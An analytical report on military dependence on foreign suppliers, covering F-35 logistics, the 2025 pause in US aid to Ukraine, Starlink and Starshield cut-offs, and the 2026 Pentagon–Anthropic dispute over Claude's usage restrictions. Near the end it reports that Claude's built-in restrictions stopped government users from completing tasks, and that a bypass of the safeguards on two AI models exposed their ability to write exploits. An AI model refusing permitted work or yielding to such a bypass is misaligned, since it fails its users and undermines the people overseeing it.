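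Israel negotiated the most independence. By Trevithick and Rogoway's account, it is the only country that may operate its F-35s outside the ALIS network, install its own software and do the heaviest maintenance itself. It still needs parts from abroad and takes American mission data. After the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023, the United States sent Israel updated files within a week and a half. *US quickly updated Israeli F-35s after Hamas attack, officials say* (Losey, 2023) describes this as part of a wider rush of parts and capabilities. Two months later, 35 of Israel's 39 aircraft were flying missions. Israel's terms therefore protect it against being watched or locked out of the network, and would give it more time if supplies were cut off. Because the United States sent help, the war did not test how long Israel could fight without it.

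No other buyer has obtained the same terms. *Jailbreaking the F-35 Fighter Jet* (Schneier, 2026) reports that the Dutch defence secretary claimed his country could "jailbreak" the jets, or break their software locks, to make them accept other companies' programs. Nobody has demonstrated this, and even a successful jailbreak would not provide spare parts or a new intelligence file.

A buyer can keep more control by helping to build the aircraft. Britain, for example, prepares mission data for its Typhoon fighters at home, because it is one of the four countries that make them. But the National Audit Office judges the F-35 many times more likely than earlier British aircraft to survive and complete an attack, so a government that turned down the F-35 to keep more control would lose more pilots against modern air defences.

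Building parts for the F-35 gives a country a little leverage. Turkish companies made more than a thousand of its parts when the United States expelled Turkey from the programme in 2019 for buying Russian S-400 air-defence missiles, and American industry found new manufacturers. Turkey never received the F-35s it had paid for. In the 1970s it had also kept paying for F-4Es that had not been delivered. Pentagon documents record that two other partner countries threatened to leave the programme because of serious problems with it, but both stayed, according to Insinna (2019), in *Two F-35 partners threatened to quit the program. Here’s why they didn’t*.

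### The pause in aid to Ukraine

Audits and contracts can establish what a fleet needs from its supplier, but they are poor evidence of whether a president would withhold it from a friendly country during a war. The pause in US support for Ukraine in March 2025 is better evidence, although Ukraine was receiving aid and was not a treaty ally.

Trump suspended military aid to Ukraine on 3 March, three days after publicly quarrelling with President Volodymyr Zelensky at the White House. By 5 March the United States had also stopped sharing intelligence, including information that Ukrainian forces used to find targets and warn of attacks. On 7 March the satellite company Maxar confirmed that the US government had suspended Ukrainian accounts on a government service that distributes commercial satellite images. The United States resumed military aid and intelligence sharing on 11 March.

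The pause may also have affected Ukraine's F-16s. In 2024 the 350th Spectrum Warfare Wing reprogrammed the jamming pods that protect these aircraft from Russian radar. Press reports in March 2025 suggested that updates for the pods had stopped, but this remains unconfirmed. A week without updates would have mattered only if Russia had changed its radars during that week.

The pause's effect on the fighting is hard to isolate. Russian troops broke through in the Kursk region during the pause. Within days of its end, they retook the town of Sudzha, which Ukraine had held since the previous summer. Some Ukrainian officers told journalists that losing American intelligence had cost lives there, a claim nobody has confirmed. But Russian forces had already been attacking Ukraine's main supply road into Kursk for weeks. The suspension of arms deliveries could not have made much difference in eight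 days, because Ukraine was still using weapons that had already arrived.

The political effect is easier to see, because American support resumed on the day that Ukraine accepted a US proposal for a 30-day ceasefire at talks in Saudi Arabia. None of the four older embargoes produced a concession nearly as fast. Ukraine had other reasons to agree, including the wish to show that Russia was the side refusing peace, and it gave up little because Moscow did not accept the same terms. Still, the pause shows that an American government would withhold battlefield intelligence from a partner under attack, and could do so within days.

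### Satellite pictures

A supplier can easily withhold satellite images because it keeps control of the satellite. A force that uses AI to pick out vehicles or gun positions can own the model and the computers but still lack recent images. In the March 2025 suspension, the US government closed Ukrainian accounts on its own service without needing a decision from Maxar. Ukraine had a partial substitute in the radar satellite images it had been buying since 2022 from ICEYE, a Finnish company.

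The restriction during the Iran war of 2026 went further. Planet Labs withheld its pictures from customers in general at the White House's request, and set no end date. It would release pictures case by case, for urgent "mission-critical" needs or when it judged that publication was in the public interest, according to the Bloomberg report that Gupta quotes. An army that relied on the company would have had to explain its urgent need to an American business, revealing where it was looking.

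The US government has also kept satellite images from other buyers by purchasing exclusive rights to them, without any order or ban. In 2001 it did this with images of Afghanistan from Ikonos, then the sharpest commercial satellite. All these methods cut off new images but leave buyers with the ones they already have, which soon become worthless to an army tracking moving targets.

### How much American equipment Europe buys

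*Europe's dependence on US foreign military sales* (2025), by the economists Juan Mejino-López and Guntram Wolff of Bruegel, a Brussels think tank, measures European purchases on a larger scale. Mejino-López and Wolff collected all 1,179 notifications that the Pentagon published between 2008 and 2025 under Foreign Military Sales, the programme through which the US government sells most of its advanced weapons abroad. Each notification announces a possible sale and lists what it would include, down to the missiles and support services.

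European notifications reached $76 billion in 2024, four times the average since 2008. Between 2022 and 2024 they equalled 51% of what NATO's European members spent on military equipment, up from 28% between 2019 and 2021. Poland accounted for over $55 billion, or 30% of the European total. The ratio of notifications to procurement varied widely between countries, and in Germany it was only about 20%.

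Some notified sales never become purchases. The data include $15 billion of F/A-18 fighters for Finland and $7 billion for Switzerland, as well as F-35s for both countries. Finland and Switzerland were comparing the two aircraft and bought only the F-35. Both F/A-18 notifications date from 2020, so removing them would lower the earlier percentage and make the later rise look steeper. The data can also miss real purchases, because Britain, Italy, the Netherlands, Denmark and Norway helped develop the F-35 and can buy it under a separate arrangement. Weapons that are ordered may take years to arrive.

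Mejino-López and Wolff find the greatest dependence in fighter jets, air defence and missiles, and in their software, maintenance and modernisation. Europe makes no equivalent for stealth fighters, long-range rocket artillery and some long-range missiles. They also warn against judging dependence by the value of imports. Several European navies use the American Aegis combat system on their warships, and Sweden's Gripen fighter has an American engine. A European government that switched from the F-35 to the Gripen would therefore still need American consent to keep its fighters flying.

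The United States also has influence through its control of delivery dates. Switzerland is waiting longer for its Patriot air-defence systems because the United States moved Germany ahead of it, after Germany had given some of its Patriots to Ukraine. Switzerland could do little about the delay, although the reason for it was defensible.

Mejino-López and Wolff argue that even a small risk of a cut-off gives the United States leverage in other matters, such as trade. Sabine Weyand, the European Commission's most senior trade official, has said that Europe accepted an unfavourable trade deal with Washington in 2025 as a direct result of its dependence on the United States for security. She has reason to blame circumstances for a poor deal, and Europe relies on American troops and nuclear weapons as well as equipment, so her statement does not show how much the equipment mattered. It is still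 a rare public admission of the unspoken influence that statistical studies of arms and compliance tend to miss.

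## The Starlink cut-offs in Ukraine

The pause in American aid in March 2025 stopped several kinds of help at once, so nobody can say how much losing any one of them mattered. The effect of losing satellite internet is easier to judge. Both armies in Ukraine came to rely on Starlink, the American company SpaceX's network of low-orbit satellites, and each lost service at a known time. Ukrainian units reportedly lost coverage in part of the Kherson region in September 2022. Russian units lost most of their access in February 2026, and Ukraine's drones lost part of theirs that October.

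The first Starlink terminals, the small dishes that connect users to the satellites, reached Ukraine on 28 February 2022, four days after Russia's full-scale invasion began. By the autumn of 2025 the country had around 200,000, according to *Tethered to Starlink* (Kuragina, 2026). Ukrainian troops use them to pass on intelligence, watch live video from drones and talk between command posts. One artilleryman said that with a live drone feed his unit could start observing a target and open fire within three to five minutes. Without it, gun crews would have to wait for someone to relay the coordinates and would shoot less accurately.

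### Kherson and Crimea in 2022

In September 2022 Ukrainian troops were trying to surround a Russian force near Beryslav, in the Kherson region. Reuters reported in July 2025 that Elon Musk, SpaceX's chief executive, had ordered a senior engineer to cut coverage in the area, and that about 100 terminals lost service. Musk reportedly feared that a Ukrainian success would provoke a Russian nuclear response. Reuters' sources said that front-line units lost their connection, their drones stopped working and their artillery could not coordinate (Zadorozhnyy, *Musk ordered Starlink shutdown during Ukraine's 2022 Kherson counteroffensive, Reuters reports*). A Ukrainian military source said that the outage contributed directly to the encirclement's failure.

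SpaceX called the Reuters report inaccurate. Musk had denied similar allegations before, and in March 2025 he wrote that "Starlink will never turn off its terminals". Reuters relied on anonymous sources, and no one can know whether the encirclement would have succeeded with full coverage. Ukraine retook the city of Kherson and the rest of the river's west bank in November 2022. If the outage happened as described, it probably let some Russian troops escape and delayed the recapture.

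People often confuse this episode with another from the same month. Ukraine wanted to attack the Russian fleet at Sevastopol, in occupied Crimea, with explosive sea drones guided through Starlink, and asked SpaceX to switch on coverage there. Musk refused, saying that SpaceX would have been complicit in a major act of war. His biographer, Walter Isaacson, first wrote that Musk had ordered engineers to turn the coverage off, then corrected himself. The coverage had never been on, although the Ukrainians had thought it was. SpaceX therefore kept an existing restriction in Crimea, whereas at Beryslav it allegedly cut off a service that troops were using in the middle of an attack, which is much harder to plan for.

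In February 2023 SpaceX's president, Gwynne Shotwell, said the company was restricting the use of Starlink to control attack drones. Ukraine got round this by using Starshield, a military version of the service that SpaceX provides under government contracts, mainly with the Pentagon. A contract that became public in December 2024 gave another 2,500 of Ukraine's terminals access to it. Ukraine's drones then depended less on Musk's judgement about escalation and more on decisions in Washington.

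### How SpaceX cut off Russian units

SpaceX never officially sold Starlink in Russia. From 2024, reports described Russian troops using terminals that middlemen had imported through third countries and registered in other people's names. In a Carnegie Endowment analysis, *How Will the Loss of Starlink and Telegram Impact Russia's Military?*, Kolomychenko (2026) explains that soldiers mostly used the terminals for internet access at the front and to relay drone video. Russia's own satellites could not do this well. Gonets satellites can carry only short text messages, and Gazprom's are in a much higher orbit, which delays the signal.

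In late 2025 Russian units began attaching Starlink terminals to the drones themselves. They started with the Molniya, a cheap drone with an average range of 30 kilometres, made partly of plywood and foam. With a satellite link, pilots could steer drones onto moving trucks up to 100 kilometres behind the front, and Ukrainian jammers had much less effect. From mid-January 2026 they also used Starlink on the larger BM-35, which reached Kyiv on 26 January. The Institute for the Study of War, an American research group that maps the war, reports these details in *Russia's Quest to Intensify The Theater-Wide Battlefield Air Interdiction Campaign* (2026). It found little evidence that Russia had put Starlink on its long-range Shahed drones in large numbers before losing access.

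SpaceX then took two measures at Ukraine's request. The first was a speed limit, under which the network dropped any ordinary terminal that moved too fast. Kolomychenko puts the threshold at 90 kilometres an hour, while TWZ's *Russian Forces In Ukraine Scramble To Overcome Musk's Starlink Restrictions* gives 75 to 90. Both figures are just below the cruising speed of the fixed-wing drones Russia was using. The limit left terminals usable for everything except flight, including in trenches, so it was a restriction, although TWZ calls it a kill switch.

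The second measure was a "whitelist" of approved terminals. Ukrainian soldiers registered theirs through DELTA, a military software platform, and civilians used the government's Diia portal. SpaceX disconnected every other terminal in the country. Until then, Russian users had been protected for two years because SpaceX could not tell which side a terminal near the front belonged to. According to Kuragina, only about half of Ukraine's own terminals had come through official channels, so SpaceX could not assume that an irregular one was Russian. SpaceX also cut off some Ukrainian units that had not registered in time, and officials updated the list only once a day. Serhii "Flash" Beskrestnov, an adviser to Ukraine's defence minister, said that this caused no serious problems.

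Published dates for the cut-off differ because they refer to different steps. The Institute for the Study of War uses 1 February, when SpaceX began restricting terminals. On 2 February, Ukraine's defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, reported the decision to create a whitelist, and on 5 February he announced that Russian terminals no longer worked. *Russians cut off from the Starlink system*, by the Polish research centre OSW, uses 5 February.

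### What changed at the front

Within hours, Beskrestnov said that Russian command had collapsed and that assaults had stopped in many areas. He had reason to exaggerate, but Russians also complained. A deputy chairman of Moscow's city parliament described "a hellish mess", and a popular military channel wrote that the army had gone back several years, to cables, Wi-Fi and radio.

OSW's account of the same week is less dramatic. Ukrainian forces attacked in eastern Zaporizhzhia on 8 and 9 February and may have advanced five kilometres in one area. Meanwhile, the Russians took several villages south-east of Sloviansk and captured the town of Shakhove after months of fighting, which they could hardly have done if their command had collapsed.

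The most direct evidence of harm concerns drones. A spokesman for Ukraine's southern forces reported fewer strikes by small piloted drones around Zaporizhzhia after the cut-off, and more by glide bombs, which don't need Starlink. Rubikon, the elite Russian unit that had led the attacks on supply roads, had been publishing videos that showed where it struck, but it stopped giving locations on 4 February. The Institute for the Study of War took this as a sign that Rubikon's campaign was suffering.

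The effect on territory is harder to measure. According to Euromaidan Press' *Pentagon* (2026), the Pentagon's inspector general cited US military intelligence in reporting that a Ukrainian offensive retook about 400 square kilometres after the cut-off and that Russian capabilities were "temporarily yet significantly degraded". Ukrainian media had earlier put the gain at up to 300 square kilometres, while DeepState, a Ukrainian mapping project, marked the same areas as a contested grey zone. Kitachayev notes in *1 Month In, How Has Starlink Shutdown Impacted Russia's War Effort?* (2026) that analysts often delay their maps to avoid leaking intelligence, which may account for some of the disagreement.

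These gains were only part of the picture, because Russia was still taking ground elsewhere. The Institute for the Study of War tracks the balance:

| Period | Russia's net gain per day, in square kilometres |
|---|---|
| January to April 2025 | 9.8 |
| All of 2025 | 13.2 |
| November 2025, the peak | About 20 |
| January to March 2026 | About 5 |
| April 2026 | −3.9 |
| January to April 2026 | 2.9 |

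The November figure is converted from a monthly gain of about 600 square kilometres, and the April 2026 figure from a net loss of 116 square kilometres. The January to March figure comes from removing April from the four-month average, which assumes that the institute counted both in the same way. All the 2026 figures leave out areas that small groups of Russian soldiers had entered but did not control. Including those areas raises the Russian advance between 1 January and 21 May to about 4.6 square kilometres a day, still less than half the rate a year earlier.

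The comparison of 2.9 with 9.8 is a poor measure of what Starlink was worth, though it is often quoted as one. It includes January 2026, when Russian drones were using Starlink more effectively than ever. It also doesn't show that the advance had already begun to slow after peaking in November.

Sources give different dates for Ukraine's last comparable gains because they measure different things. In the last two weeks of February, Ukraine took more ground than it lost for the first time since its summer 2023 counteroffensive. Novaya Gazeta Europe's *ISW* (2026) reports that April was Russia's first full month of net losses since August 2024, when Ukraine seized part of Russia's Kursk region. The Pentagon's statement that these were Ukraine's first gains since 2023 makes sense only if it excludes Kursk. Semafor avoided the problem by calling them the largest "domestic" gains in more than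 two years.

### Other reasons for the Russian slowdown

On 10 February, a few days after the whitelist took effect, Russia's internet regulator began slowing down Telegram, a messaging app that Russian troops used to send coordinates, share drone video and coordinate air defence. The authorities later agreed to postpone the slowdown in the war zone, so its effect at the front may have been small. But the effects of losing Starlink and Telegram are hard to separate, because Starlink had also given soldiers a way to reach services that Russia blocked, and a unit without a connection could not use Telegram at all.

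Ukraine had also been getting stronger for months. From August 2025 it hunted Rubikon's drone operators, and late that year it stepped up its attacks on Russian air defences. It had reorganised its army into corps and made DELTA compulsory for every unit, which gave commanders a shared picture of the battlefield. Since December, Russia had reportedly been losing soldiers faster than it recruited them. Mud also slows Russian advances every March and April. The Institute for the Study of War's *Ukraine's Intermediate-Range Strike Campaign and New Mechanized Attacks* (2026) weighs these factors and concludes that Ukraine exploited the cut-off, but that the cut-off was "not the monocausal reason" for the change.

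Ukraine asked for this cut-off and could prepare to take advantage of it, so it was not a true natural experiment, in which the timing would have been unrelated to the fighting. Ukraine's attack in Zaporizhzhia began three days after the Russian terminals stopped working. Russia's loss of 400 square kilometres therefore reflects both the cut-off and the offensive, and the same cut-off might have led to a much smaller loss in a quiet month. A buyer should still find this worrying, because a hostile supplier or its ally could choose the moment just as carefully.

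American intelligence judged that in March Russia still had an advantage in most kinds of military activity. In the bargaining models' terms, SpaceX was not a pivotal supplier to Russia. Its withdrawal probably helped turn a slow Russian advance into a brief retreat, but it did not decide the war.

### How Russia replaced Starlink

Kolomychenko argued in late February that the Russian army could operate without Starlink. She expected slower communications and trouble with drone video, "but not the collapse of command systems". Command posts away from the front could use cables or larger fixed antennas, and Russian troops still had their radios.

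The first substitutes arrived within days. By 9 February, according to Beskrestnov, Russia was sending the front large numbers of terminals for its Yamal and Express satellites. The terminals restored some internet access, but with longer delays, and their antennas were bigger, used more power and were harder to hide. Some units put their satellite equipment well behind the line and passed the signal forward through a chain of Wi-Fi relays. The relays worked best on tall structures, where Ukrainian drone pilots could see and attack the soldiers installing them.

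For long-range drones, Russia relied more on mesh networks, in which each drone passes the signal to the next until it reaches the operator. Such a network needs many drones in the air at once, all with suitable modems. Mesh networks had worked before the cut-off, including in a 1 February attack on a bus carrying miners, but they could not easily give a single cheap drone the range that Starlink had provided.

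Others tried to get back onto the network. Ukraine's security service said it had detained people whom Russia had recruited to register terminals under Ukrainian names. The Ukrainian analyst Ivan Stupak told Kitachayev that this was unlikely to work for long, because SpaceX could see that a terminal was on the Russian side of the front. Even if the registration worked, the speed limit would stop anyone from using the terminal on a drone.

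Stupak guessed that a real replacement would take about three months, while a Ukrainian drone commander told the BBC it would take six. Russia's main hope was Rassvet, its own network of low-orbit satellites. The first launch, planned for December 2025, slipped to March 2026. The satellites then stayed at an altitude of around 500 kilometres instead of reaching the planned 800, according to Supercluster's *What We Know About Russia's Answer to Starlink*, and at least one fell out of orbit. In September, Gutterman wrote in *Russia's Starlink Rival Faces Problems In Orbit And Threats On The Ground* that Moscow might still have to wait years, partly because it lacked ground terminals.

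Yet by early November Ukrainian military intelligence said that Russia was already using Rassvet for military communications over Ukraine (Flynn 2026, *Russia using own version of Starlink for military comms over Ukraine*). Militarnyi's *Defence Intelligence of Ukraine* (2026) adds that the system was making strike drones more accurate and harder to jam. A third batch of satellites was in orbit by 4 December. Beskrestnov had said that Ukraine had six months to develop jammers against the system, and warned that time was running out (quoted in Vivdych 2026, *Russia puts a third batch of Rassvet satellites in orbit*). Rassvet is still far from a full replacement for Starlink, because a few dozen satellites can cover any one place only some of the time.

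Kolomychenko's view has held up well for command and control, since the Russian army kept functioning and was soon using other links, but less well for drones. Russia needed about nine months to start flying drones on its own satellite network, longer than either forecast, and during that time Ukraine's drones dominated the roads behind the front. A state with less money and no space industry might never have managed it.

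### Washington restricts Ukraine's drones

By the autumn of 2026 Ukraine was using Starshield to fly drones that hit Russian trucks, depots and air defences as much as 200 kilometres behind the front, and to guide interceptors against jet-powered Shaheds. The February speed limit had not affected these drones, because Ukraine's military terminals had access to Starshield. On the morning of 14 October the drones began to lose their connection above 160 kilometres an hour. Beskrestnov said in The Insider's *SpaceX limits StarShield speeds on Starlink terminals used by Ukrainian drones* (2026) that nobody had warned the Ukrainian military.

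The speed limit fell to between 60 and 80 kilometres an hour the next day and rose again the day after, according to Meduza's *How Ukraine's military uses Starlink* (2026). Units had to keep testing how fast they could fly. Pilots lost control of their drones if they exceeded the limit, but staying under it gave Russian gunners more time to shoot. A Ukrainian commander said his unit lost over $1 million worth of drones on the first night.

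Oko Gora, a project that counts strikes from public footage, recorded 71% fewer hits on Russian equipment that day than its average for the previous month. The exact figure is not very reliable, because it covers a single day and depends on what units chose to publish. But it is better evidence of cause and effect than anything from February, because Ukraine did not choose the date and could not prepare, and the drop came on the day of the change. The drop followed only a partial shutdown, in which Ukrainian commanders could still talk to their troops and watch video from slower drones.

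The limit came during a dispute over Ukraine's bombing of Russian refineries, which President Trump blamed for high fuel prices before the November midterm elections. Washington wanted the attacks to stop, and American envoys had complained about them to Ukrainian officials in Miami on 9 October. Two US officials and a Western official told Reuters that the order to slow Starshield came from inside the White House (*Order to limit Starshield for Ukraine came from inside White House*, The Straits Times, 2026). A senior US official replied, "No such request was ever made by the president," which left open whether someone else in the administration had made one.

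Musk's explanation changed. On 15 October he wrote that the US government owned and controlled Starshield, so any limit was a matter for the military or the president. After full speed returned on 24 October, he said, "We simply enforced our terms," and claimed that SpaceX had closed a loophole through which Ukraine used the civilian service for lethal attacks. *Full speed returned to Ukraine's satellite links on Saturday morning* (Zoria, 2026) reports both statements. When Ukraine complained of new limits in November, SpaceX told Kyiv that there were none and blamed "some kind of technical issue", according to *The real cost of Ukraine's Starshield limits* (Cook, 2026).

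The slowdown came close to Gupta's soft kill switch, but it was only partly deniable. Ukrainian pilots noticed it at once because their drones kept losing contact at the same speed. But they could not establish who had ordered it, and so whom they had to persuade. Over two days, Ukrainian officials telephoned the White House, the State Department and the Pentagon to find out.

When the service came back, Ukraine's defence ministry measured stable connections at over 400 kilometres an hour. Blann and Morton (2026), in *Ukraine says Starlink speed limits lifted after a slowdown*, report that Russia had agreed three days earlier to resume talks with Washington and Kyiv, and that the two sides had just accepted a local ceasefire. The White House may have been rewarding progress in the talks or reacting to the bad publicity. President Zelensky announced on 12 November that the limits were already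 back, and two soldiers told Cook that theirs had never been lifted. The midterms were over by then, so the election alone cannot explain the policy.

The new limits depended on location. Washington already barred Ukraine from using Starshield to hit targets inside Russia, and *Zelensky says Starshield restrictions give Russia more room to attack* (Hourani, 2026) reports that the ban now also covered part of occupied Ukraine. Zelensky objected that this partly recognised the occupied territories as not Ukrainian. In late November a senior Ukrainian officer said that the speed limit applied only over those territories. *Starshield speed restrictions apply only to Russian-occupied territories* (Myronyshena, 2026) reports that some missions there suffered extremely high losses and that commanders cancelled others. The supplier had in effect chosen where its partner's best drones would work badly,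 and it could change that area without sending troops or signing an agreement.

Two experts quoted by Semafor called SpaceX "a gatekeeper in orbit" after the February cut-off. The description best fits 2022, when Musk seems to have made the decisions himself. In February 2026 the company acted for the Ukrainian government, and in October it probably acted for the American one.

### From satellite links to AI

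Starlink carries data and doesn't make decisions, so these episodes are evidence about AI only where an AI system depends on its supplier in a similar way, as a hosted model does. The provider of a hosted model could restrict its use more precisely than SpaceX, which could enforce rules about a terminal's location and speed. For example, the provider could block requests to plan an attack on a refinery while still allowing requests to plan the defence of a power station.

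Enforcing such rules also gives the supplier information. SpaceX had to know where the terminals were to impose a speed limit over occupied territory. A Pentagon official wrote to a US senator in 2024 that the company had readily provided information for investigations into Russia's use of its terminals. It is not publicly known how much the company has told anyone about either army's movements.

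During the cut-offs, drones crashed, flew too slowly or never took off, but no reports describe SpaceX or Washington steering one against its owner. Encryption is part of the reason, because a company that carries a pilot's properly encrypted commands can block them but cannot easily forge new ones. That protection does not extend to AI, because a model that chooses targets or plans routes produces the commands itself, and its developer may have shaped how it does so.

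Replacing an AI model may also take less time than replacing a satellite network. Russia had to build and launch satellites. An army with enough computers of its own could load an open-weight model within days, though it would still have to adapt and test the model. The nine months Russia needed are therefore a poor guide to how long an army would go without AI.

AI is also one way to reduce dependence on Starlink. Kuragina thinks Ukraine's most realistic option is to combine several communication channels with drones that can find their targets on their own. A speed limit on the satellite link would affect such drones much less, but Ukraine would then depend more on whoever makes the drones' chips and AI models.

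## Disputes over who controls military AI models and cloud services

The best-documented dispute between an armed force and the maker of its AI model is a domestic one, between the Pentagon and Anthropic. In early 2026 they fell out over how the US military could use Claude, Anthropic's family of models. The resulting lawsuits produced sworn evidence, of a kind buyers rarely see, about what an AI developer can still do to a customer after delivering a model.

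### What the Pentagon and Anthropic wanted

US intelligence and defence agencies began using Claude in 2024. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the Pentagon started using a dedicated version, Claude Gov, in March 2025. Anthropic's terms allowed the military to analyse foreign intelligence and carry out offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which Claude could pick a target and launch a strike by itself. The Pentagon accepted these terms at first. It gave the company a top-secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 signed an agreement with it worth up to $200 million.

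That autumn the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform. The Pentagon now wanted Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two prohibitions. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing, and that existing law did not account for how much surveillance AI makes possible. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

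The Pentagon also had a good argument that in a democracy, elected governments and the law determine how an army fights, and a supplier that prohibits a lawful use puts its judgement above both. The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, told Anthropic that other vendors "would never hold any veto power" over his department. Anthropic could answer that it was only describing the limits of its product, as any manufacturer does. That answer is more convincing for autonomous weapons than for surveillance, where much of Anthropic's objection was to what the law permitted.

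Two incidents made the Pentagon more suspicious of Anthropic. In December 2025 the company's negotiators offered to consider exceptions to the prohibitions if the Pentagon called them when the need arose. They may have meant to show flexibility, but Under Secretary Emil Michael took the offer as a demand for a role in approving operations. Then an Anthropic executive asked a contractor about Claude's part in a military operation abroad, which press reports identified as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January. Michael wrote that the question raised doubts about whether the company might disable its software. Anthropic called the episode a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the Pentagon that the company had no objection to that use of Claude.

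On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would either designate it a *supply-chain risk*, which would shut it out of defence work, or use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without restrictions. He was threatening to treat the company either as a danger to national security or as essential to it. Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using its products. Hegseth announced the designation and added that no company doing business with the US military could do business with Anthropic. He signed the formal determination on 3 March. The following morning Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract, saying he thought they were "very close".

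### Replacing Claude

Trump and Hegseth both allowed the military up to six months to stop using Claude, and Trump threatened Anthropic with prosecution if it did not help. The Pentagon evidently could not give up the model immediately. Claude was the first such model on its classified networks. It was also one of the tools in the Maven Smart System, a platform built by the data company Palantir, which US forces have used to plan strikes in Iraq, Syria and Iran.

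In *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem*, Toh and Mullins (2026) wrote in late October that it was still unclear whether the Pentagon had found an adequate replacement for Claude. They said it was using OpenAI's models more widely but was struggling to remove Claude from its most important systems. The press reports they cite for this difficulty date from March, which makes them weak evidence for the autumn.

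Replacing a model is slow partly because the Pentagon and its cloud companies test each new one for security and performance before anyone may use it in operations. Other software and staff routines will also have come to depend on the old model. Toh and Mullins mention a US Navy cloud system that could not be moved off Microsoft's Azure service without being rebuilt.

The Pentagon had already lost an AI supplier in 2018, when Google withdrew from Project Maven, which produced the Maven system, after thousands of Google employees protested. No government had asked Google to withdraw. Palantir soon took over the work.

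Claude kept working during the 2026 dispute. The Pentagon was ending the relationship and could choose how quickly to do it, whereas a buyer that loses access to a hosted model has to manage without it until it finds a replacement.

### What the courts decided

Anthropic sued in two courts because Hegseth had used two laws. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in California ruled for the company. In his memorandum justifying the designation, Michael had warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a war. By the time of the ruling, the government no longer argued that Anthropic had secret access to the models it had delivered.

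According to the evidence before Lin, once Anthropic hands a model over to the Pentagon or a contractor, it cannot open, alter or shut down the model, or see what users type. The model does not change on its own, and Anthropic cannot patch it like ordinary software. To update it, Anthropic has to train a replacement. The two prohibitions existed only in the contract. If the Pentagon had broken them, Anthropic could not have stopped it and might never have found out.

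Lin concluded that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it in public. The law behind this designation covers the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage a system, and she found that Anthropic did not fit the definition. She doubted that officials believed their own warnings, because they had kept negotiating with Anthropic and were discussing work with it on its newer model, Mythos. She also said that the Pentagon was free to buy its AI from another supplier.

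Thayer (2026) objected in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty an army faces when an essential supplier "reserves control over lawful military uses". Thayer had filed a brief supporting the government in the other case, where the court took a similar view.

On 25 September the U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit upheld the second designation by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). It applied a 2018 law that covers the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product to surveil, deny or disrupt its use. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that motive does not matter. He accepted that Anthropic had good intentions, but the company builds restrictions into Claude, and these had more than once stopped government users from completing tasks. In the incident that government lawyers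 cited repeatedly in California, users at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, had been using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem.

Anthropic argued that it had no kill switch. At the hearing in May, Judge Katsas put that concern aside and asked instead about the model's unpredictability, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). The government's lawyer said there was a "very real prospect of new red lines". The majority later answered the kill switch argument by saying that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version, and that the Pentagon cannot rely on systems "trapped in amber", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

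Whatever its legal merits, the majority's reasoning describes well how a model supplier keeps its influence. A developer with no access to the copy a buyer is using still decides which requests the next version will refuse. If the buyer needs each new version to keep up with its enemies, the developer regains influence with every release.

Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She read "manipulate" alongside words such as "sabotage" and concluded that the law covers deception, not a contractor openly enforcing its terms. She warned that Anthropic's replacement would face the same choice between agreeing to the Pentagon's demands and being officially labelled a threat. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) likewise argues that the ruling treats ordinary licence terms as hostile acts. CCIA, a technology trade association, supported Anthropic in court.

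The two rulings conflict less than the headlines suggested. The appeals court had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower law, and neither court found that Anthropic had tampered with a deployed model. But Lin thought the Pentagon was retaliating for Anthropic's public criticism, while the appeals court thought it was responding to the company's refusal to accept a contract term.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The request was still pending on 20 November, so the second designation remained in force. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to rehear the case because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

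### If the buyer had been a foreign government

The Pentagon is part of the government that has authority over Anthropic, so it had powers over the company that a foreign defence ministry would not have. A foreign ministry could not use the Defense Production Act against an American company, threaten its executives with American prosecution or stop its other customers from dealing with it.

The Pentagon also benefited from judicial caution in April, when the appeals court refused to suspend the designation while the case continued. According to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial interference with military supply in wartime. American courts could be similarly reluctant to intervene if a foreign army sued over a service that the US government had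 ordered cut off for national security reasons.

A European army's alternatives also differ from the Pentagon's. The Pentagon turned from Anthropic to OpenAI, another supplier under US law, but a European army that made the same switch would still depend on the US government.

The dispute could also have harmed foreign companies that had no part in it. Hegseth's ban on doing business with Anthropic covered any "contractor, supplier, or partner" of the US military, which would include many European arms manufacturers. Lin found that Hegseth had no legal authority to impose it.

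The appeals court's reasoning gives foreign buyers more to worry about than the Pentagon had. Two American judges accepted that a domestic company was a security risk because it trains the models, even though it had no hidden access. A foreign defence ministry could say the same about nearly every model it can buy, and would have less influence over the developer. The prohibitions might also not protect the ministry's own people, since the one on mass surveillance in the Pentagon's terms applied to the surveillance of Americans.

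### Washington's limits on foreign access

On 12 June 2026, less than four months after objecting to a private company's veto, the US government used a veto of its own by requiring a licence for foreigners to access Fable and Mythos. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, the order was reportedly triggered by a way of bypassing the models' safeguards, which exposed their full ability to find unknown software flaws and write code to exploit them.

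The order affected businesses and government offices that had built the models into their work, and some stopped in the middle of a task. Most had no contractual remedy, because the supplier was obeying the law and had not breached its contract. There is no public report of an armed force losing an operational system.

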